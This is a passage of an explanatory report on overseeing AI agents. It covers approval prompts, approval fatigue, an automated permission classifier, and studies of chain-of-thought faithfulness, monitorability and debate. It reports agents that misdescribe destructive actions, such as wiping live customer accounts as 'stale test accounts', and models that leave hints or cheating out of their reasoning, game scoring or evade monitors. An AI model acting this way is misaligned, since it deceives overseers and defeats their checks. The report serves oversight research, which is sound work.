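The account-deletion example looks like this when the description and the call stand side by side.

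| | Agent's description | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "clean up" | Delete accounts; permanent: yes |
| Environment | "test" | Database: live |
| Filter | "stale" | No login for 90 days |
| Number of rows | Not mentioned | Not in the call; a count returns 1,840 |

Anyone who reads the call can see that it will reach the live database and that nobody can undo it. The call also shows the faulty filter in full, but the filter looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that annual customers log in about once a year. The row count of 1,840 might alert that reader if the company expected to remove only about 200 accounts.

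The row count is usually not a parameter, because it depends on what the database contains. A developer could add a parameter that sets the maximum number of rows each deletion may match, such as 250. The software would then stop a call that matched more.

The description exposes a different error, the mismatch between the customer accounts the company asked about and the agent's "test accounts". The word "live" reveals it here too, but parameters can look fine when the purpose is wrong. Suppose an agent asks to delete ten accounts from the test database, with the description "Remove the accounts that make the sign-up test fail". The call is harmless, but the description shows that the agent is removing the evidence of a bug instead of fixing it.

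### What parameters add

The main advantage of showing the overseer a tool call's parameters instead of the agent's description is that the parameters are what will run, provided the application executes the same call it displayed. The same condition must hold for the approval of a payment to be binding.

Software can also check parameters with fixed rules, such as "refuse any deletion on the live database". Such a rule applies the same way on the hundredth call as on the first. In Claude Code, rules that forbid a tool apply in every permission mode. AWS recommends using fixed logic to set a request's final risk rating, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be misled into rating the request as low-risk.

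UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, separates four checks on a request to publish student grades:

- whether the request has all its fields;
- whether the course and the students exist;
- whether this agent may publish grades at all;
- whether a person approved these exact scores and recipients.

A request can pass the first two checks and fail the third. No program could reliably apply any of them to "sort out the grades".

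Exact fields also let software work out a command's effects in advance. For the account deletion, it can count the accounts that match the filter. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, meaning changes the user has not yet recorded in the project's history, Claude Code runs its own status check and tells its automated reviewer whether such work exists. Before a push, which sends code to another repository, it also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

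Finally, parameters leave less room for favourable wording. An agent can describe customers' accounts as "stale test accounts", but it can't write "test" in the database field and still reach the live database. But the agent also names the files it creates, so a script called "remove_test_accounts" could contain anything.

### What the description adds

AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the likely consequences. Vajha makes nearly the opposite complaint. Both are reasonable, because a reviewer may need the summary to understand why the agent proposed a call and the call itself to know what it will do.

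A description also helps people who can't read the call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this command as an example:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in the current folder and all the folders inside it. Anthropic argues that nobody should expect an office worker to judge such a command. Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, relies on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that confines the agent's code to the folders the user has shared. The description "Delete temporary files" would be easier to read than the command, but the reader would again have to trust the agent's account of what the command does.

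The application can supply some of the missing context. It already holds the user's request, so it could display "remove customer accounts that nobody uses" directly above the call. The reviewer could then compare the call with a purpose stated in the user's words rather than the agent's.

### Where exact parameters fall short

A tool call's parameters don't always show what the call will do. If an agent asks to run `python cleanup.py`, the prompt contains the complete command, but the person learns little more than a file name. The script could delete one test account or the whole database. Showing the script would help, but the reviewer would then have to find the fault by reading code, and programmers often missed planted defects even in short exercises.

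Permission to run any Python script is close to permission to do anything. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. Many users let agents run any Python script to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had nearly as broad rules for Python or similar languages.

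Other parameters refer to content that can change after the approval. The command `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs the Python packages listed in a file. If the list does not fix a package's version, the command may fetch a newer version than the reviewer had in mind. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, raised this problem in March 2026, citing an attack that morning involving the LiteLLM package. Remote tools carry a similar risk. Anthropic notes that a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change how it behaves at any time.

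Content hashes address part of this problem, because an approval can cover the hash of a file as well as its name. UT Austin illustrates the method with a make-up quiz. The software prepares a request containing the course, the quiz, one student's identifier, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. The request also states the preconditions that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz is not yet published. The person's approval applies to a hash of this whole request, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software recalculates the hash and rechecks the preconditions. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

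The preconditions are necessary because a hash of the request doesn't capture the state of the world. The condition "No login for 90 days" will have the same wording tomorrow but may match 1,863 accounts instead of 1,840. The software could instead hash the list of matching accounts, so that any change to the list would void the approval. As with payments, a hash also doesn't show whether the approved action is safe.

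Two tool calls that are harmless separately can do damage together. In a hypothetical case, an agent asks to delete old backups to free up disk space, and the overseer approves because the live database is intact. An hour later the agent asks to delete unused accounts. The overseer approves again, believing that a backup could restore any account deleted by mistake. Both prompts were accurate, but to recognize the danger, the overseer would have needed to see the earlier call beside the later one and would still have had to connect them.

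The last limit arises when an agent delegates. It can start a helper agent with a tool call whose main parameter is a prose instruction, such as "Tidy up the accounts database". The approval prompt can display this instruction exactly, but the helper still chooses the database and the filter.

Delegation can also make a task look more authorised than it is because, as Anthropic explains, whoever reviews the helper sees the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts, while it can still tell that the instruction came from the first agent and not the user. It then checks each of the helper's actions, and reviews the full record when the helper finishes. The check on each action is the one that could stop the account deletion, because the instruction may not mention it and the final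 review comes too late.

### Approval fatigue

All of this assumes that the user reads the approval prompt. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve everything else. Anthropic found that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each request as more came in. Users approved 93% of prompts in its March 2026 figures and 97% by August.

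A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer. The published totals imply these counts:

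| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

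The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved ordinary commands at the same 97% rate as Claude Code's users, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, so their approval reduced the odds that a command was dangerous by only about a tenth. The testers could see the command itself, so displaying the exact parameters provided little assurance.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. Still, NVIDIA and AWS both warn of the same habit without giving figures.

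One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code later gained a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can write only to its working folder and has no network access by default. According to Anthropic, this cut the number of approval prompts by 84%.

Organisations can also reserve prompts for consequential actions. UT Austin suggests letting agents read files and make local edits automatically, notifying people about shared drafts, requiring exact approval for emails, grades and software releases, and requiring two people or an emergency procedure for deleting data. AWS accepts that a reviewer may approve a routine operation once for all future uses, if the approval covers only a specific command, parameter shape or resource. NVIDIA is stricter and wants a separate approval for each action that would otherwise break out of a sandbox, such as opening a network connection.

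Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. This compromise may be a sensible use of their attention, but it relies on their noticing a problem before the agent does something an interruption can't undo, such as deleting accounts.

### Why auto mode's reviewer does not read the agent's prose

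In auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, answers approval prompts in place of a person. Fixed rules apply first, then most file reads and edits within the working folder go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. The permission modes documentation lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions.

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to its calls or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and descriptions because the agent might argue in them that its action is safe, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it, and this could mislead the classifier. It removes the tool results because web pages and files can contain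 an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at judging overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Because Anthropic added the messages and results together, the published result doesn't show how much of the decline came from the messages. When the classifier was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needed information about the purpose of an action, and the user could supply that. Anthropic has since added the project's standing instructions to the classifier's input and removed tool calls that only look something up.

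One drawback of this design is that the classifier may be unable to determine where a parameter came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

These are the main error rates Anthropic has published:

| Test | Published | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees | March 2026 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
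| 52 real overeager actions | March 2026 | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | March 2026 | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | August 2026 | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | August 2026 | 7% missed, down from 12% |

The 17% miss rate is the closest measure of the mistakes an overseer would worry about in ordinary work, but it is based on only about nine missed actions out of 52, giving a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rate may differ. The Apollo figure comes from attacks designed to find weaknesses and is not a forecast for everyday use.

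In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but too readily treated the user's words as consent. A user might have written "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The documentation now tells users that to clear a block, they must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch. This resembles a binding approval, except that a model interprets the wording.

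Even with a low false-alarm rate, a classifier can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistaken. Sending every block to a person would bring back some of the fatigue that auto mode is meant to relieve. Instead, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

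Evidence from real use favours auto mode, with reservations. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it, so the test could show little benefit.

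Anthropic concedes in its March account that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits to any protection that depends on a model's judgement. An organisation can use auto mode inside a sandbox, which limits the damage from any harmful action that auto mode misses.

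### Previewing the effects

A person reviewing the account deletion would benefit from a third kind of information, a preview of what the call would change. Before asking for approval, the software could run the filter without deleting anything and report, "1,840 accounts in the live database, of which 212 have a paid subscription. This cannot be undone." Even a reader who knows nothing about annual billing can tell from the 212 paying customers that the filter is faulty.

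The surrounding software has to produce this preview, because one written by the agent would be another self-report. UT Austin also recommends recording the predicted effects and comparing them with the observed ones. If the preview listed 1,840 accounts and the database lost 1,863, the overseer would know something had changed in between.

Some actions cannot be safely tested first, such as a request to another company's service that has no test mode. A preview also shows only the effects its developer thought to measure, so the 212 would appear only if the developer had chosen to count subscriptions.

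| | What it shows | What it hides | What it costs to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | The purpose, and how the agent understands the task | Whatever the agent left out or got wrong, including the real target | A few seconds and no expertise |
| Exact parameters | The operation, target and settings that will run | The purpose, the contents of scripts and references, and the combined effect of several calls | Seconds for named fields, much longer for a script; requires expertise and sustained attention |
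| Previewed effects | What would change, and how much, at the time of the preview | The purpose, later changes in the data, and effects nobody chose to measure | Little time to read, but developers must build the preview, and some actions don't allow one |

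## Access to the agent's reasoning, in full or summarised

A preview can show that 212 paying customers would lose their accounts, but not whether the agent knew this when it wrote "stale test accounts". The agent's chain of thought might show whether it knew. Many agents run on reasoning models, which write intermediate text before each answer or action, and this text can contain doubts and intentions that are missing from the stated plan. The account-deletion agent might have written, "The test database refuses the connection. The live one has the same table, so I'll use that." An overseer who read this would have refused the call.

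This works only if the reasoning contains whatever led to the action and the overseer sees the reasoning itself. Many products show a summary instead.

### Three texts with different readers

| Text | Who writes it | Who uses it | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The agent | The agent, as working notes | Mainly the answer or action that follows |
| Displayed summary of the reasoning | Usually a separate, cheaper model | The user | Whatever the developer wants from the summarising model |
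| Stated plan | The agent | The user | Often the text itself, because graders can see it |

Training that rewards plans for looking good shapes the plan's wording directly, but shapes the reasoning text mostly through the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of reasoning text more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a narrative of how the model thinks. An agent that depends on these notes will do worse if they are wrong, so training for good results should also favour usable notes. Usable notes may still explain the model's thinking poorly. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text is an important part of the process that produces the answer, but not a faithful account of the computation behind it.

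Asking an agent to write out its reasoning in its reply is not a full substitute for seeing its thinking. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two kinds of text in six models and finds systematic differences in features such as self-talk, backtracking and checking. For some models, one or two features were enough to tell them apart more than 90% of the time. The differences grew on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to see the reasoning.

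### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

Reasoning text is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers plant an influence and look for it:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the model now answers C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

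faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

The hint represents any influence an overseer would want to know about, such as text on a web page that steers a shopping agent towards an overpriced shoe.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations.

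Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so an overseer who relied on their reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

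Results from other studies vary widely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested Chen's six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged consistency hints, which appeal to an earlier answer, least often (35.5% of the time).

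Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in how models answer ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and change its argument to support each answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so.

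### Reasoning compared with the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis by the same researcher, comes closer to an overseer's position. It covers 10,506 cases in which the 12 models chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searches the reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
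|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in 33% of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who read only the reasoning. The difference was extreme for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained hint-related words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did.

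The 88% is probably too high. The search counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "professor", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning, for instance when the model restates the question. For hints that appealed to a professor's authority, the search found such words in the reasoning in 97.5% of cases. When a language model classified nearly the same cases, it counted the hint as acknowledged in only 53.9%. Young accepts that the choice of classifier can change these rates a great deal. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the method that produced it, and the difference between 39% and 59% for DeepSeek-R1 does not show that anything changed between the two studies.

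The gap between reasoning and answer is harder to dismiss, because the same word search covered both. Part of it must come from length, since the reasoning is usually much longer. The gap also doesn't show that the models were concealing anything, because nobody had asked them to list their influences. But a completion report is also short and written for the user, so an overseer who reads only the report would miss the same kind of information.

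### How OpenAI measures monitorability

An overseer often doesn't need an agent's reasoning to be fully faithful, but does need it to make bad behaviour detectable, a property researchers call monitorability. Reasoning can have one property without the other. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor may fail because the reasoning is unfaithful or because the task is too difficult for the monitor to judge. In its security test, a panel of language models fell short even though it had the reference answer.

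In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests that the company now uses for its new models. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers know the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test.

| Type | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
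|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the answer | A hint in the prompt |
| Process | Which steps the model took | A mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a particular property | Code that games its own scoring |

The researchers run each test with a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. All three also see the task's inputs. The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

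g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and is honest in another 100. A monitor that catches 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the honest ones, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Monitors with the same score can provide different levels of assurance. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and clears 80% of harmless ones also scores 0.72. If 5% of all runs are harmful, 1.2% of the runs cleared by the first monitor are harmful, compared with 0.65% for the second, but the second raises twice as many false alarms.

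Hint tests need one more correction, because some runs would have reached the hinted answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the runs that gave the hinted answer and divides the monitor's detection rate by the smallest share of them that the hint must have caused. If a hint raises the share of runs giving that answer from 20% to 80%, it must have caused at least 60 of every 80, or 75%. A monitor that flags 60% of the runs giving that answer then scores 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

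In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions, and monitorability generally rose as models reasoned for longer. The second result is an average across tests, so the length of a particular piece of reasoning is not evidence that it is honest. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

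How much a monitor gains from seeing the agent's reasoning depends on the kind of fault. According to OpenAI, a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. The reasoning matters more when an honest mistake and a deliberate act look the same, for example when a model does badly on a test, possibly on purpose.

Reasoning can also show what an agent took into account. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce violations, the model considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time, and often went on to attack targets outside it. An action log would have shown the attacks but not that the model had first considered the limit. The reasoning did not establish intent, however, because the model also frequently considered that the environment might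 be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how far this affected its actions.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The best argument for relying on reasoning text is that a model can't do some tasks without it. A planted hint such as "the answer is C" takes no working out, so the model can use it while writing about something else. But if using a hint requires several steps of calculation, the model has to write those steps out. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a hint, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

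Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, extending an earlier test of Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, the rate at which each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint was higher than the rate at which it gave that answer with no hint. Another version of the write-up, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports that the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate was close to the level without a hint. The models mostly failed to use those hints, so this is weaker evidence than cases in which they used a complex hint and wrote it down.

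*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports a counterexample in which two small models gave the hinted answer to some questions only when they could reason first, yet the monitor did not always detect the hint's influence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that necessary reasoning can also be wrong. In its arithmetic experiments, readers could see incorrect derivations in text that a model needed, even though there was no monitor to evade.

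The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that, without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 answer questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability, and that this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The Astra system card cites British tests that suggest a roughly tenfold increase. If the two measurements are comparable, the increase would bring the time to around half an hour.

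Three minutes is already enough for the failures that concern an overseer of the account deletion, because an agent can write "test accounts" in place of "customer accounts" without any calculation. The argument from necessity therefore gives the overseer more assurance against an elaborate scheme than against a misleading phrase.

A reader is more likely to catch an honest mistake in an agent's reasoning if the agent identified its own uncertainty. If the PocketOS agent's reasoning had contained "this key is probably limited to the test environment", a reader could have questioned the "probably". An assumption that the agent did not treat as uncertain would appear in the reasoning as a fact, or not at all.

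### Why some developers keep graders away from the reasoning

If a model sometimes admits to cheating in its reasoning text, a developer could penalise the admission during training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* recounts that Baker and colleagues tried penalising bad reasoning in 2025, and the models went on cheating with harmless-looking reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning text. If cheating still earns a better score on the task, leaving it out of the text earns more reward overall than stopping.

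Lang and colleagues' analysis of RLHF predicts this, because once a grader scores the reasoning, the model is rewarded for making it look good, just as it was with the installation log in their CUDA example. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses automatically, makes models' accounts of what influenced them less faithful.

OpenAI therefore says it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. It also publishes monitorability results in the system cards for its new reasoning models. The policy has a drawback, since a developer who sees a model planning to cheat has to discourage the cheating without penalising the sentence that revealed the plan.

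An organisation could undo this protection by accident if overseers read an agent's reasoning before approving its calls and the developer later trains on their approvals. Overseers would reject calls when the reasoning alarmed them, so training would favour reasoning that doesn't alarm them, and the reasoning would become another self-report.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough either, because rewards that depend only on the final answer do nothing to keep it readable. Young cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, whose reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

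### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored reasoning texts from Google DeepMind's and other models on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly, but the researchers noted that their method does not replace testing models that try to evade monitoring.

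In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, had more control over what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. In March, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Thinking had controlled only 0.3% of its longer reasoning texts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

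OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. The first caveat covers only part of the evidence, because Astra's reasoning was also less informative on the standard tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of that gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the system card compared texts of equal length.

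The gap did not close on two tests. In one, planted changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to them. In the other, which set impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code tidying, whereas Sol had more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. For a reader, though, the effect resembles "stale test accounts", and here the favourable wording appeared in the working notes themselves.

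Monitors that read only actions and outputs, however, did better on Astra than on Sol. On two tests, this was because Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often. Some of the other differences rest on very few cases, and one came mainly from two misses.

The cause remains unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning was involved, and finds that the model's control over its reasoning rose along with its ability to work without reasoning. If that is right, a developer can keep graders away from the reasoning and still lose monitorability as models improve. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways of showing that a model is well aligned, and it is studying alternatives, including monitoring internal activations.

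### What a summary of the reasoning loses

Few users could read the full text even if it stayed informative. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), an OpenAI model assessing European human rights cases used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's interface can return a summary of this reasoning but never the original. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts, although the model had used thousands of tokens of reasoning in those cases too.

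*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares summaries with the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models on competition mathematics. The hidden text was about five times longer than the summaries. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. In 9 of 18 hidden texts from Claude Opus, the model stated the answer before deriving it. An overseer would want to know this, because a derivation written to fit an answer is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

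A summary a fifth the length of the original could keep everything that matters, but only if the summarising model picks out the right details. The decisive remark may be half a sentence, such as "the live one has the same table". A summary that read "The agent resolved a connection problem and continued" would be accurate but useless to an overseer because it omits that remark. The summarising model is also typically less capable than the model whose reasoning it summarises. It may not share the agent's bias towards getting its plans approved, but it can only work with what the agent wrote.

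Neither comparison measures how many faults an overseer would miss by reading the summary instead of the full reasoning. A developer could measure this by running OpenAI's tests twice with the same monitor, first on the full reasoning and then on the summary. Emmons and Zimmermann's coverage score would also work on summaries, and the summary about formatting would score close to zero.

For now, the people with the most to lose from an agent's action often see the least of its reasoning. The company that approves the account deletion gets a summary, while the developer can run a monitor on the full reasoning, as OpenAI does for Astra's use of tools. The company then depends on what the monitor flags and on whether anyone passes that information on.

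## Critics, debate and monitors that cite evidence

A company that sees only a summary of its agent's reasoning needs a person or system to read the full record. In research on scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision reliable when the overseer cannot judge the work unaided, other models do this job. A second model can list the faults in an agent's plan, argue against the plan in front of a judge, or search the action log and point the overseer to the relevant entries.

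### Critiques written by a second model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of longer texts. Reviewers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. The critiques also helped reviewers find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

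Unlike an agent's self-report, a critique gives the overseer something to check. If a critic writes "The call names the live database," the overseer can look at that field in the call without having to trust the critic. A critique can also suggest a test. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many reviewers who missed a silent defect had run checks that could not expose it, and a critic might have suggested trying a refund.

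Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. They found evidence that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in their critiques. For example, a model might rate the account-deletion plan as 90% likely to be harmful but write only "Consider confirming the scope." An overseer who saw only the critique would not know that the model considered harm very likely.

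The larger models in Saunders's experiments were better critics, but their answers were also harder to critique (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to computer code. Their critics helped people find bugs but also reported some that did not exist.

### A debate over the account deletion

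Because a critic may invent problems, an opponent should be able to rebut it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Training would reward whichever side the judge found more convincing.

In a hypothetical debate, two copies of a model argue over whether the company should delete the 1,840 accounts. The first argues that nobody has logged in to any of them for 90 days, so nobody uses them. The second replies that the filter also catches customers who pay annually, and names account 5512 as an example. The first suggests that this customer may have left without cancelling. The second cites a payment made three weeks ago for the coming year, and a login every January for four years. The judge looks up both entries, finds them, and rejects the plan.

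The case for the plan was that all the accounts were unused, so one account in use was enough to refute it, and the judge did not have to examine the other 1,839. The second debater had a reason to find the clearest counterexample, which saved the judge the search.

If the plan were safe, the second debater would have no such account to name, and the judge could treat that failure as evidence that the plan is safe. This partly solves a problem with informed oversight, which is that an honest agent cannot give a short proof that its work has no hidden flaws. But the strength of the evidence depends on how well the second debater searches. If neither debater thinks of annual customers, the judge will approve the deletion.

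### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who hears from only one side can check any answer that has a short proof. For instance, a seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies apart may be hard to find but is easy to check.

With two debaters, the same judge can settle a class of problems called PSPACE, which is believed to be much larger. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially (roughly, at a manageable rate) with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Working out who wins from a position in a board game can be such a problem. There are far too many continuations to examine, but two expert players can play out one of them, each choosing their best moves, and the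 judge only has to see who won.

The result assumes that both debaters always find their best arguments, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step. The number of rounds must also grow no faster than polynomially. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should put learning at its centre, rather than draw the "tempting" conclusion from this result that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Real debaters have to learn their strategies from a judge who makes mistakes.

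### Experiments with a text the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

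The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. A judge who could not read the story therefore knew that verified quotations appeared in it. A debater could still quote selectively, but its opponent could quote the omitted text. An action log can serve the same purpose in a dispute about an agent, because software can confirm that a cited tool call took place.

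Much of the benefit in this experiment may have come from getting the evidence to the judge. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the judge could already see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

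Consultancy is the closest laboratory equivalent of an overseer who hears only from the agent, so its comparison with debate matters more here than the raw accuracy figures. In many of these experiments, though, researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant argued for its own answer.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

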